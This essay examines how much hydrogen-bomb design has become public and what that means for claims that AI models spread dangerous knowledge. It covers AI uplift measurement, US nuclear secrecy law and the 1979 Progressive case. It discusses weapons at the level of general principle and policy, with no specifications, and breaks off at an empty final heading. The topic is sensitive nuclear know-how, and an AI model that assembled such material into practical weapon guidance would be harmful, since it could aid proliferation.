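# How much of thermonuclear weapon design is public, and what that means for the argument that AI spreads dangerous knowledge

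## What is a thermonuclear weapon, and what is the argument about?

A thermonuclear weapon, or hydrogen bomb, is a nuclear weapon in which a fission explosion sets off fusion reactions. Such weapons can be hundreds of times more powerful than the bombs that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945. American scientists confirmed the central idea in a test in 1952, and for most of the next three decades the US government treated it as the prime example of what a state must keep secret. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine from printing an account of the idea, then dropped the case. By 2008, plans of the weapon's inner workings had appeared in children's schoolbooks, as the historian Alex Wellerstein noted in *From classified to commonplace*.

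Some people take this history to show that AI has nothing dangerous left to reveal about nuclear weapons. Others reply that a fact is more useful to someone who wants a bomb when an AI patiently explains it on request than when they have to find it in a library. Understanding this disagreement requires a little physics and clear definitions of "design", "public" and "help".

### Fission, fusion and why one comes first

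Fission is the splitting of a large atom. When a neutron, an uncharged particle found in the nuclei of atoms, strikes an atom of uranium or plutonium, the atom can break into two smaller ones, releasing energy and more neutrons, which can split more atoms in a chain reaction. A power station keeps the chain reaction steady and uses the heat to make steam, while a fission bomb lets the reaction grow uncontrolled. In fusion, two light atoms, such as hydrogen, join to form a heavier one and release energy, which is how the sun shines. The US Department of Energy's *Fission and Fusion* (2021) explains both processes to the general public in a few paragraphs.

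A fission bomb requires fissile material, either enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either is an industrial undertaking. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) attributes the world's past success in detecting secret weapon programmes to the difficulty of getting this material and the visibility of the plants that produce it. Fusion requires enormous temperature and pressure, which a thermonuclear weapon creates with a fission explosion. The fission part of the weapon is called the primary, and the separate part it ignites is called the secondary. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Handbook* (2020) states that "energy from the primary initiates the explosion of a secondary".

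So a hydrogen bomb needs a working fission bomb. Someone who understood the secondary perfectly but had no fissile material would have nothing to ignite it with. Allison and Herzog mention a "pure-fusion" warhead, which would need no primary, but they present it as a breakthrough that AI might one day bring to states that already have nuclear weapons.

A country that can build a fission bomb can't necessarily build a hydrogen bomb. The scientists who built the first atomic bombs expected the hydrogen bomb to be a simple upgrade. According to Wellerstein, the physicist Edward Teller spent nearly a decade looking for a way to build one, and none of his early ideas worked. A suggestion from the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam led to the first workable proposal in 1951, more than five years after the United States began making fission weapons.

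A group with no nuclear weapons must first build a fission bomb, while the famous secret concerns the second step, turning a fission bomb into a thermonuclear weapon. Wellerstein observes that when American fears shifted from rival states to terrorists, the crude fission technology of the 1940s came to look more dangerous than the refined thermonuclear warheads that spies had once prized.

### What "design" runs together

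Is the design of the hydrogen bomb public? The question has no single answer, because "design" covers at least four kinds of knowledge.

The general principle, that a fission primary ignites a separate secondary, fits in a sentence or a simple drawing. A workshop would also need detailed specifications, such as exact shapes, materials and tolerances, before it could make anything. A person can know the principle without knowing any of the specifications, just as someone can explain how a jet engine works without being able to design one that would run.

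Another kind of knowledge lies in the computer programs that weapon designers use to calculate how a device will behave, and in the test data behind them. Designers trust these programs because they have compared the results with measurements from real explosions. The United States carried out 1,054 explosive nuclear tests before it stopped in 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2025), and its laboratories now assess the condition of their warheads without nuclear explosions. A newcomer who obtained one of these programs would still lack most of the evidence that its results are right. How far better simulation can make up for missing tests is disputed. Allison and Herzog think newcomers can increasingly replace full-scale testing with modelling software, much of which is commercially available or free.

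Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice and from colleagues, and that they find hard to write down. An experienced machinist can hear when a cut is going wrong, and an experienced physicist can tell which odd readings to worry about and which to blame on the instrument, but neither could put all of this into a manual. The Congressional Research Service cites a government estimate that the American weapons complex employed over 115,000 people at 14 sites by the end of the 1980s, and some of what those people knew must have been tacit.

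### How open is open?

"Public" needs the same treatment. Information about nuclear weapons comes in four grades of openness.

Some of this information is declassified, meaning the government has formally decided that it is no longer secret. The earliest large release was the Smyth Report, the first official account of the wartime bomb project, published days after the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. A reader of declassified material knows that the government vouches for it.

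Other information is published but unconfirmed. Howard Morland, the journalist whose article led to the 1979 case, pieced his account together from public sources and conversations. During the case, a college newspaper printed what Wellerstein calls "another quite different account" of the same secret. Without official confirmation, readers cannot easily choose between incompatible accounts, and both could be wrong. Even after publication, US law can treat such material as Restricted Data, its category for secret nuclear information, no matter who wrote it.

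Leaked information is genuine secret information that got out without permission, though not necessarily to the public. In 1999, for example, a congressional committee reported that China had stolen advanced American thermonuclear designs. A theft like that reveals the designs only to the government that stole them. This matters for AI because a developer who gathers text from the open internet won't collect designs that only governments hold.

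The rest is still secret, so far as anyone outside can tell.

Information can move from one grade to another. David Greenglass, a machinist at the Los Alamos laboratory during the war, passed details of the Nagasaki bomb to the Soviet Union. At that point the details were leaked but unknown to the American public. The Atomic Energy Commission, then in charge of nuclear weapons, allowed him to describe the design in open court at the 1951 trial of Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, and newspapers reported it widely.

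The grades apply separately to each kind of knowledge, so the claim that "the hydrogen bomb is public" may be true of the general principle but false of the specifications. Much of the argument about AI comes from people having different kinds of knowledge in mind.

### Hazard, uplift and baseline

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) introduced the term "information hazard" for a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Calling information a hazard in this sense does not settle what to do about it. Bostrom catalogued the ways in which knowledge can cause harm, but expressly left aside how common or serious they are and how they compare with the benefits of openness.

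Three entries in his catalogue bear on nuclear weapons. A data hazard comes from specific data, and his example is a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details. The idea of using fission to make a bomb might be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, and merely demonstrating that a bomb is possible is informative too. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to an especially potent idea, even one already in print. A would-be attacker faces a vast number of possible methods, and pointing to a promising one shortens the search.

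A hazard in this sense is only a possibility of harm. To ask how much an AI model adds to it, researchers use the notion of uplift: how much a tool improves someone's chance of success over what they could do without it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, measure it as a ratio:

U = (performance of people with AI) ÷ (performance of people without AI)

A value of 1 means the model made no difference, and a value of 5 means people did five times as well with it. The people without AI still have search engines, documents and other ordinary resources, which make up the baseline. Without these, the unassisted group would do badly and the model would look more dangerous than it is. Vaccaro and colleagues complain that developers who test models by trying to provoke harmful answers rarely report any such baseline, so readers can't tell whether a web search would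 have produced the same alarming material. Some developers have written the baseline into their own rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one whose danger threshold is "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)" that would let a non-expert reliably produce and deploy a weapon of mass destruction.

A higher ratio can accompany a smaller absolute gain. Suppose, for illustration, that a model raises a lone amateur's chance of success at some task from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, and a well-funded team's chance from 40 per cent to 60 per cent. The amateur's uplift is 3 and the team's is only 1.5, but the model has added 0.2 percentage points to the amateur's chance and 20 to the team's. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) similarly warns that, with biological weapons, states may gain less in relative terms because they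 can already do so much, but a modest improvement in their capabilities may matter more in absolute terms.

The uplift ratio is also hard to interpret when the unaided chance of success is zero. If someone can do a task only with the model's help, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat that result as an alarm that calls for the closest scrutiny. But a person with no fissile material has no chance of building a nuclear weapon with or without AI, and zero divided by zero is undefined. The same person might still show large uplift in answering exam questions about nuclear physics, so any claim about uplift has to specify the task.

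### The two arguments

With these distinctions in hand, it is possible to state both arguments at full strength.

The public-availability argument is that an AI model trained only on public text has no secrets to reveal. The general principle of the hydrogen bomb has been in print since 1979, and anyone could find it in a library long before chatbots existed. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, makes this argument in *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*, an October 2025 article by the journalist Matthew Gault. The AI developer Anthropic had built a filter to detect worrying conversations about nuclear weapons. Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, replied that a model is only as good as its training data, and that the filter is irrelevant if Anthropic's model never had access to nuclear secrets.

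Defenders of this argument also hold that information was never the obstacle, a point that would stand even if models knew more than Khlaaf supposes. Morland worked out an account of the secret without extensive scientific training, so Wellerstein reasons that it could hardly have been out of reach for a government with a nuclear programme. Such a government, he argues, needs materials, experience with fission weapons, trained people and a large industrial base. He adds that no new country developed thermonuclear weapons in the remaining years of the Cold War, with the possible exception of Israel. Since a decade of open publication had no visible effect on who possessed the weapon, defenders see no reason why a more convenient way of reading the same publications should have one.

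The information-hazard argument starts from how hard it is for most people to find and understand what is public. Morland needed two years of searching public sources, talking to former laboratory employees and trying out his ideas on physicists. Most people could not do this, because they cannot follow the technical literature, tell a sound source from a bad one, or work out what to ask next. A capable model can gather the scattered pieces, explain them at whatever level the user needs, and answer follow-up questions. Facts that are harmless one by one may be less so once they are collected and ordered. The argument already assumes that every piece is public, so pointing this out does not rebut it.

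A model may also be able to extend what it finds. In 1945 atomic scientists argued against secrecy by saying that there was no "atomic secret" to keep, because the bomb rested on facts of nature that any scientist with the proper resources could discover. If good enough physicists can rediscover those facts, a model that is good enough at physics might do so too, and the lack of secret documents in its training data would then offer less protection than Khlaaf suggests.

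Allison and Herzog make the most ambitious version of the argument. They argue that developers train general-purpose models to excel at mathematics, programming and science because customers pay for those abilities, and that the models gain competence relevant to weapons as an unintended result. Such models may guide less experienced staff through work that once required specialists, and so lower the barrier of tacit knowledge as well as the barrier of information. In the worst case, they imagine systems that rival whole weapon design teams within a few years. This is a forecast, and they describe the formal model in their paper as a way to structure thinking, not as a predictive tool. Herzog and four co-authors repeated the warning about proliferation more briefly in *AI is changing biological and nuclear risks; governance must change accordingly* (2026). In *Nuclear safeguards for AI*,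 Anthropic argues more cautiously that reactors and weapons share the same physics, and that as models improve, somebody has to keep checking whether they supply dangerous technical knowledge.

Both camps can accept that the general principle is public and that nobody builds a nuclear weapon without fissile material. They disagree about how much a conversation with an AI could help someone go from reading about a weapon to making one, and about whether that help would matter to someone who still had no fissile material.

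## How does the law keep nuclear weapon information secret?

Scientists kept nuclear secrets before any law required them to. In February 1939, weeks after experiments in Berlin showed that neutrons split uranium, the physicist Leo Szilard began asking colleagues in the United States, Britain and France to hold back papers on fission, for fear that Nazi Germany would use them. This first attempt failed, partly because of poor communication with the leading French group. In April 1940 an admiral at a government committee meeting told the scientists to impose whatever censorship they liked, because the government would do nothing. By June a committee of scientists was reviewing fission papers before publication. It promised that withheld papers would eventually appear under their original dates, so that nobody lost credit.

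One of those papers reported that a common material worked well in reactors. According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, a history of the American system, German scientists measured the same property incorrectly and turned to a scarcer material, which they never got enough of. Quist thinks their programme might have gone quite differently if they had seen the American result. The case suggests that withholding even a fact of nature can delay a rival, though this delay also depended on the rival making a mistake.

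The army took over the bomb project in 1942, and General Leslie Groves, who led it, insisted on compartmentalisation, which meant that people received only the information they needed for their own jobs. Civilian science administrators had adopted the practice two years earlier, partly to convince the military that academics could keep secrets. Quist describes at least one significant delay caused by compartmentalisation, and an allegation that it almost led to an accidental chain reaction at a uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

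### The Smyth Report

Groves also commissioned the Smyth Report, written by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. Officials reasoned in 1944 that releasing some information would make the rest easier to protect, according to *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, a history by OSTI, the Energy Department's scientific information office. In *Publication of the "Smyth Report"*, written in 1962, Smyth recalled that the people responsible for security thought complete secrecy was impossible because so many people had worked on the project. They wanted an official account to set the limit of what anyone could say.

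Information had to pass three tests to get into the report. First, it had to be important to a reasonable understanding of the project or of real use to American scientists. Second, competent scientists had to know it already or be able to work it out from what they knew and the fact that the project had succeeded. Third, it had to have no real bearing on bomb production, or be something that 15 scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover in a well-equipped college laboratory within a year. The report left out the construction of the bomb itself. Because the third test depended on how hard a fact was to rediscover, a fact that failed in 1945 might pass later, once more people had the training or the instruments.

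The War Department released the report on 12 August 1945. In the foreword, Groves told readers not to ask for more and warned that anyone who disclosed or obtained further information without authorisation would face "severe penalties under the Espionage Act". Secrecy News (2021), reviewing Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy, quotes his observation that "disclosure could be a form of control as well". The government did not control who read the report, however, and Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn read a copy on his way to the Gulag.

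### Secret from birth

After the war, Congress had to decide how much of this system to keep. Senator Brien McMahon's first draft of a law, in December 1945, would have left basic science free and restricted only the related technical information, but legislators found they could not separate the two. In early 1946, news broke of Soviet atomic spying in the United States and Canada, at a time when many in Congress already doubted that the Espionage Act was strong enough. The final law controlled almost all atomic information, both scientific and technical.

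The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian body, and a category of information called Restricted Data. The category covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", as well as data on producing fissile material and using it to generate power. It excluded only data that the Commission decided it could publish "without adversely affecting the common defense and security".

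Under this definition, the whole subject starts out secret, and the government decides only what to release. A document's contents can be Restricted Data even if nobody has reviewed or marked it. This doctrine is called "born secret" or "born classified". Its rationale is that a new discovery might be so dangerous that it needs control before any official has had time to look at it.

Ordinary classified information, such as a military plan, becomes secret only when an official with the right authority decides to classify it. The president sets up this system by executive order. Much of this information also becomes public automatically after a set time, but Restricted Data never becomes public automatically.

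Information can be Restricted Data no matter who produced it, so a physicist who worked out something new about weapons at home, with no government contract, could be holding Restricted Data. Quist points out that such a person might not be allowed to possess their own work, because they lack a security clearance. Congress outlawed only communicating the result to anyone without authorisation, not working it out.

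### Censoring a bomb that nobody could build

In January 1950 President Truman announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would go ahead, and he ordered officials not to discuss it. The Atomic Energy Commission told its scientists to avoid discussing even the unclassified "technical aspects" of the weapon. According to Physics Today's *H‐Bomb Talk Restricted* (1950), the Commission later withdrew the wording of its order, but apparently not the order itself.

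Hans Bethe, a physicist who had worked on the wartime bomb, had meanwhile written an article for the April issue of *Scientific American*, urging the country to reconsider building the new weapon. According to the magazine's own history of the episode, the Commission saw the article because Bethe had shown a draft to colleagues, and it telegraphed the magazine after printing had begun. On 20 March a Commission agent burned 3,000 copies and supervised the melting of four printing plates. The article appeared with several sentences removed. Gerard Piel, who ran the magazine, said the deleted statements included information already in print. He protested that strict compliance with the Commission's policies "would mean that we could not teach physics". By 1 April the story was on the front page of the *New York Times*.

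Accounts differ on how voluntary this was. Quist describes the magazine complying with a request, while Scientific American describes an agent seizing its copies. Either way, no judge ruled on whether the deleted sentences were Restricted Data. The timing is also strange, because the Commission censored the article, which argued against building the weapon, a year before the first workable proposal for one.

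Bethe did not oppose secrecy in principle. Secrecy News reports that he thought the basic idea of the atomic bomb had involved no real secrets, but said of the hydrogen bomb that "this time we have a real secret to protect".

Private parties usually complied without a court case. In the 1960s four companies stopped private research on uranium enrichment because the Commission asked them to. Quist counts only one lawsuit over Restricted Data against a private party that refused to comply, the 1979 case against *The Progressive* magazine.

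### The 1954 Act and its penalties

By 1954 American companies wanted to build nuclear power stations, and President Eisenhower wanted to share civilian nuclear technology with friendly countries. Both plans required information that the 1946 Act kept secret. Congress replaced that law with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which is still the basis of the system. Restricted Data remained born secret, and Congress added the word "design" to its definition. But the new Act also made information easier to release, because the Commission could now declassify anything it could publish "without undue risk to the common defense and security" (U.S. Code, *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*). Officials had struggled to show that a release would do no harm at all, as the old test required, whereas the new test let them accept some risk of harm.

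Congress also created the category now called Formerly Restricted Data, which is still secret despite its name. It mainly covers the military use of nuclear weapons, such as how many there are and where they are kept. Soldiers need this information, and the category lets them see it with an ordinary military clearance. The Commission and the Department of Defense had to agree before moving information into the category. They also had to agree before declassifying it, and the president settled any disagreement.

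The criminal penalties depend heavily on what the accused person intended or had reason to expect. The U.S. Code sets them out as follows.

| Who | Act | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | Communicating Restricted Data | Intent to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage | Life in prison, or a shorter term and a $100,000 fine |
| Anyone | Communicating Restricted Data | Reason to believe that someone will use it for either purpose | 10 years in prison and a $50,000 fine |
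| Anyone | Acquiring Restricted Data | Intent to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage | Life in prison, or a shorter term and a $100,000 fine |
| Present or former government employees, military personnel, contractors and licensees | Knowingly giving Restricted Data to an unauthorised person | Knowing, or having reason to believe, that it is Restricted Data and that the recipient is unauthorised | $12,500 fine |

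The 1946 Act allowed the death penalty for the most serious cases until Congress removed it in 1969. "Reason to believe" is a much lower standard than intent. A prosecutor only has to prove that a writer had grounds to expect that someone would use the data to harm the United States or benefit another country, even if the writer wished no one harm. Someone who reads Restricted Data out of curiosity lacks the intent that the acquisition offence requires. The insider offence does not require any thought of harm, but it carries only a fine.

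Prosecuting someone for publishing a secret can't make it secret again, so Congress also let the government act before publication. Another section of the U.S. Code allows the Attorney General to ask a court for an injunction to stop anyone who "is about to engage" in a violation. A judge can therefore block an article before it is published, but American courts are very reluctant to do that because the Constitution protects the freedom of the press.

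### How a secret stops being one

The Department of Energy took over the Commission's authority over these secrets in 1977 and now decides what to release. A federal regulation, 10 CFR part 1045, sets out its procedure. The department's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) contains the revision that took effect in January 2019.

Anyone inside or outside government may propose in writing that the Department of Energy declassify information. The Associate Under Secretary for Environment, Health, Safety and Security decides, jointly with the Department of Defense if the information is Formerly Restricted Data. Officials may not keep information secret to hide lawbreaking or mistakes, prevent embarrassment, or restrain competition.

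The Department then starts from a set of presumptions. It presumes that basic science is open, as are the general effects of nuclear weapons and general descriptions of how plants produce nuclear material. It presumes that detailed designs, specifications and functional descriptions of nuclear explosives are secret, even for retired weapons. A presumption can give way in a particular case, and the official has to weigh seven criteria:

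- whether the information is so widely known or so obvious to experts that calling it secret would damage the credibility of the system;
- whether publication would help someone develop countermeasures or otherwise put an American weapon at risk;
- whether it would significantly help an adversary to develop or improve nuclear weapons, or to produce the material for them;
- whether it would help terrorists to do so;
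- whether it would harm foreign relations;
- whether it would benefit the public, for instance through debate, education or economic growth;
- whether it would make a government programme cheaper or more acceptable to the public.

The Department of Energy added the criterion on terrorism in the 2018 revision. It did not assign weights to the criteria, so two careful officials could reach different answers. If there is significant doubt about whether new information needs to be secret, the Department is not allowed to classify it.

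That rule is hard to reconcile with the doctrine of born secret. If information is secret from the moment it exists, officials can only decide whether to release it. Quist, discussing an earlier version of the regulation, doubted that the Act gives them any discretion over whether to classify. The conflict is greatest for privately generated information, which only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify, personally and in writing. The Department must then publish a notice, which need not reveal any details. The first such decision came in June 2001 and concerned a laser process for separating isotopes. Congress never repealed the born secret doctrine for private discoveries, but the Department has bound itself to a procedure that looks much more like ordinary classification.

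Leaked information stays classified unless the Department of Energy declassifies it, which the department will consider if the leak is "sufficiently authoritative or credible". In the meantime, people with access to secrets may not comment on the leak, even to confirm that a published claim is accurate, because confirmation could do more damage than the leak. This is why so much published material about thermonuclear weapons remains unconfirmed.

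### Secrecy in Britain, Russia and France

Other nuclear powers protect similar information through different kinds of laws. Britain's Atomic Energy Act of 1946 was close to the American approach. The act made it an offence for anyone, including private citizens, to pass on certain information about atomic energy plant without a minister's consent, even if no official had marked it secret. Russia's 1993 law on state secrets lists the kinds of information the state may classify, including the development and production of nuclear munitions, and officials then classify particular items.

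France's Penal Code likewise protects defence secrets that officials have formally classified. Its Heritage Code also permanently closes public archives whose release could help someone design, make, use or locate nuclear weapons. Like the definition of Restricted Data, that rule depends on what a document contains, but it applies only to public archives, not to what a private citizen works out.

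### Can facts of nature stay secret?

Many of the scientists who built the bomb thought that a system like this could not last. In November 1945 Groves asked Richard Tolman, one of his scientific advisers, to draft a declassification policy. Tolman's committee, which included J. Robert Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence, did not believe that concealing scientific information could help national security in the long run. It accepted that close control might make sense if war was likely within five or ten years, but warned that the same control would weaken the country "disastrously" over perhaps twenty years. Quist records that in August 1946 the senior scientists who reviewed documents for release told Groves that "the facts of nature cannot long be kept as classified information", and that trying to keep them secret even for a year or two did not serve the national welfare.

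Officials who favoured secrecy argued that even temporary secrecy was useful, because the longer a rival takes to build a weapon, the more time there is to prepare or negotiate. In the 1946 Act, Congress barred exchanges of information on industrial atomic energy with other countries until international safeguards were in place, which treats secrecy as a way to gain time. How useful that time is depends on what a government expects to happen during it, and the Tolman committee and its critics could agree on the physics while disagreeing about the likelihood of war.

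The scientists' objection is also stronger for some kinds of knowledge than for others. It is strong for a property of uranium, which any competent physicist can measure, but weaker for the way a particular factory solved a particular problem, which is not a fact of nature in the same sense. Smyth made this point in defence of his report, saying he had left out technical information that was enormously valuable to anyone building weapons but of little use to a citizen trying to understand them. The Department of Energy's presumptions draw much the same line between basic science and detailed designs.

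By 1962 Smyth had come to think that a few months' delay, or even a year or two, had not mattered much. He pointed out that the United States had never officially released any information on the hydrogen bomb, yet the Soviet Union had built one "with great rapidity". The example shows that official silence could not stop a state with its own physicists and a large weapons industry, but not how much sooner the Soviet Union would have succeeded if the Americans had published.

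## How did the central idea of the hydrogen bomb become public?

In 1976 the physicist Herbert York, a former head of the Livermore weapons laboratory, published a history of the decision to build the hydrogen bomb. He argued that extreme secrecy had prevented any true debate about the weapon, but admitted to leaving out "one truly central technological fact", the precise nature of the 1951 proposal by Teller and Ulam. According to Wellerstein, Howard Morland, a young journalist and Vietnam veteran, thought the omission undermined the book's argument and set out to find the missing fact.

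Most of the press would not have joined him. In 1971, the *New York Times* won the right to print the Pentagon Papers, a leaked history of the Vietnam War. But three years later, a congressman asked one of the paper's executives about printing plans for a nuclear weapon, and the executive said he had "no difficulty whatsoever" with treating the hydrogen bomb as off-limits.

### Morland's search

Morland found a publisher in *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly in Madison, Wisconsin. Its editor, Erwin Knoll, explained in a June 1979 talk archived by Minnesota Public Radio (MPR 1979) that he wanted to publish the article because he suspected secrecy mainly helped officials avoid awkward questions. When Representative Ron Dellums asked why the government was making more plutonium, the Department of Energy replied that his questions were classified. When residents of Honolulu asked what would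 happen if an airliner crashed into the warhead bunkers the Navy was building near the main runway, the Navy refused to discuss it, and a federal judge upheld the refusal.

By Knoll's account, Morland had taken two undergraduate physics courses. He read encyclopedias and library books, went on a tour that the Department of Energy arranged, and interviewed government scientists with the department's permission. Knoll said the research took six months, while Wellerstein says it took two years. Knoll may have counted only the work for the magazine. He insisted that Morland always identified himself as a reporter, accepted nothing off the record and never looked at a classified document.

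On 27 February 1979 the magazine delivered the article to the Department of Energy and asked it to verify the technical accuracy, which would have been difficult to do without confirming a secret. Within three days, according to Judge Robert Warren's opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), officials told the editors that the article contained Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts so that the rest could appear. On 7 March the magazine's lawyer answered that it would publish unless a court stopped it. The government sued the next day, and on 9 March Warren temporarily blocked publication.

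### Scattered pieces or a new whole

The government sought an injunction under the Atomic Energy Act's "reason to believe" standard. Under the born secret doctrine, it did not matter that Morland was a private citizen.

Government lawyers conceded that some of the article's contents were already public, but said that its core had never been published. They also argued that even information from public sources could become secret if someone drew it together in a way that threatened immediate and irreparable harm. They strongly emphasized concepts that nobody had yet disclosed "in conjunction with one another". On this view, a court should compare what the new publication would enable readers to do with what earlier ones already enabled, rather than just check whether a fact has appeared in print.

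The defence replied that anyone diligent could find the same information and that other nations already had it or could get it, so the editors had no reason to believe that printing it would harm the United States. It also argued that prior restraint, or blocking publication in advance, would violate the First Amendment's guarantee of a free press, because the country was not at war and the predicted harm was conjecture. Knoll and Morland added that citizens needed the information to judge nuclear policy for themselves.

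Both sides submitted sworn statements from scientists and officials, and *The Progressive* printed excerpts in May 1979 as *The United States vs. The Progressive*. Hans Bethe supported the government, which had censored an article of his in 1950. He wrote that sizeable portions of Morland's text, despite some technical errors, should be Restricted Data, and that he did not believe scientists outside the weapon programmes knew the concepts in it. Theodore Postol, a physicist at the government's Argonne laboratory, used Bethe's 1950 article as a source in an affidavit for the defence.

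The defence also relied on an encyclopedia article by Edward Teller. Postol argued that any competent physicist who studied it would soon reach Morland's conclusions, and one affidavit said this would take hours. Government witnesses answered that turning public material into Morland's account took extensive analysis and creativity. They said the published literature mixed correct hints with incorrect ones and suggested many possible designs.

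Few of these witnesses were well placed to judge how hard it would be for someone who did not know the idea to work it out. A defence affidavit said that weapon scientists find it difficult to judge what an outsider could deduce because they work with secret documents every day. Physicists who had read Morland's article before going back to the encyclopedia could overestimate what an outsider would deduce, because they already knew what to look for. Five university physicists who testified for the defence had not read the article. The government had denied clearances to three of them before the hearing, and the other two refused on principle to apply. They could therefore say what physicists commonly knew, but not whether Morland had added to it.

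The only evidence from people who did not already know the answer was informal. George Rathjens, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had for years challenged his graduate students to produce a workable design. None had succeeded. This counts against the estimate of a few hours, though nobody recorded how hard the students tried.

Some defence witnesses made concessions that came close to the government's claim about concepts disclosed together. One acknowledged that Morland might have gathered scattered public information in a way nobody had before, and another that a new presentation of old material can contain things not yet in print. These concessions did not settle whether the new arrangement was dangerous. A physicist who accepted that the article identified a general method said it was "not nearly enough" for another nation to develop and manufacture a weapon.

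### How the judge weighed the risk

Warren considered appointing a panel of independent experts but decided this would only add more conflicting opinions. He concluded from the affidavits that the article contained vital concepts he could not find in public sources and was more comprehensive and detailed than anything published before.

Warren also gave weight to the skill Morland had needed to recognise which facts were relevant, ask the right questions and make the right guesses. He compared Morland to the physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. Other readers saw the same photograph, but Taylor's result was not obvious to them. By this reasoning, the defence could not prove that a conclusion was public just by showing that the facts behind it were.

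Warren did not think the article was a do-it-yourself guide. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote, because the work requires a large, sophisticated industry and a group of resourceful scientists. He worried that a medium-sized nation with both might use the article to avoid blind alleys. He recalled that French physicists in the late 1930s had made an elementary oversight about chain reactions that no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year. Only five countries had the hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American success, which Warren took as a sign that the information was harder to obtain than the defence claimed.

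Two Supreme Court decisions made it harder for the government to justify blocking publication. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the court had allowed prior restraint only in exceptional circumstances, such as an attempt to publish troop movements in wartime. In the Pentagon Papers case, it had refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret study. Warren distinguished the second case because the study described events between three and twenty years old, the government had shown little danger beyond embarrassment, and no specific statute had applied. He then reasoned that because modern war could begin without warning, technical information about the hydrogen bomb was comparable to the troop movements in *Near*.

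What decided the matter for him was a "disparity of risk". If he wrongly stopped the article, he would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but a later court could correct the error. If he wrongly allowed it, the mistake "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation", and no court could correct that. In modern terms this is an expected-cost argument. Let p be the probability that publication leads to catastrophe, C the cost of the catastrophe and S the cost of suppressing the article. A judge who compares only these should stop publication when

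p × C > S

If the possible harm is close to unlimited, almost any probability above zero is enough to justify a restraint. Unless the law also required a minimum probability, a judge could use this argument to suppress anything with a conceivable connection to nuclear war, including much of physics. The Pentagon Papers case had supplied something like a minimum, since two of the justices would allow a restraint only for direct, immediate and irreparable harm. Warren found that the article met this test because it would speed up other countries' work. But one of the government's witnesses had said that the existing thermonuclear powers took between two and nine years to get from a fission explosion to a thermonuclear weapon. The harm is not immediate in any ordinary sense if it comes only after years of work that a country must first decide to do.

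Warren seemed reluctant to block the article. He acknowledged that, to his knowledge, no American court had ever restrained a publication in this way, and that "wise, intelligent, patriotic individuals" held opposite opinions. The Federation of American Scientists, whose members included half of the country's Nobel laureates, had urged both sides to settle out of court. It predicted that similar conflicts could arise over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA. On 26 March Warren offered the parties a panel of five mediators, with two weapon scientists, two media representatives, and a lawyer or retired judge as chair. He gave them until two o'clock that afternoon to decide. The plea for voluntary cuts failed, according to the newspaper report *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb*, and Warren issued a preliminary injunction, which would hold until a full trial.

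### The report on the library shelf

The injunction also restricted what the editors could say. Knoll told the MPR audience that he could not confirm or deny other people's published accounts. That spring, Joe Manning, a reporter for the *Milwaukee Sentinel*, published his own articles on thermonuclear weapons after a week of research in public libraries. Knoll could not say whether Manning was right and could only offer the articles to the court as evidence that the material was easy to find.

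Dmitri Rotow, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union, embarrassed the government more seriously when he found secret reports on weapons on the open shelves of the Los Alamos laboratory's library. Officials had declassified two such reports by mistake. In June the government conceded, in a signed statement that Knoll read aloud, that one of them contained the three concepts it had called the essential secret of the hydrogen bomb, and that a competent scientist who had read the report would gain nothing significant from Morland's article. Its declassification notice dated from 1973, and by Knoll's count the report had been on the open shelves for at least three years. Officials marked it secret again in May 1979, two months after the lawsuit began.

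The reports on the shelf came from the Livermore laboratory, and their discovery undercut one of the government's affidavits. Roger Batzel, the laboratory's director, had sworn that he would have known if the data in the article had ever been public.

The defence asked Warren to lift the injunction, but he refused in a June 1979 opinion, also titled *United States v. Progressive, Inc*. Relying on an earlier appeal court decision, he held that secret information enters the public domain only through official disclosure, because readers believe an official who is in a position to know but discount a reporter who may be guessing. He did not count accidental declassification as official disclosure, and he thought the government could still limit the damage by preventing further release. He could not tell whether foreign scientists or spies had read the reports. Knoll claimed that the librarian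 remembered Rotow because Rotow, unlike other visitors, was not a foreigner.

Warren then turned to the newspaper and magazine articles, which the government dismissed as "literature of speculation". He agreed that they mentioned ideas that might or might not matter, whereas Morland specified the key concepts and explained them together. Warren added that at the time of the March injunction, he had found that two of the three concepts were possibly public already. He had based the injunction on the third, which he had not found anywhere. He therefore never had to decide whether a combination of entirely public facts could itself be secret, as the government had argued. An AI model that only recombines what it has read would raise that question.

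His definition of the public domain also has a practical weakness. A foreign physicist who copied the report in Los Alamos would have learned just as much whether it was released by mistake or deliberately, and the injunction could not make anyone forget it. The definition may still be a sensible way to decide whether the government has given up its legal claim to a secret.

### How the case ended

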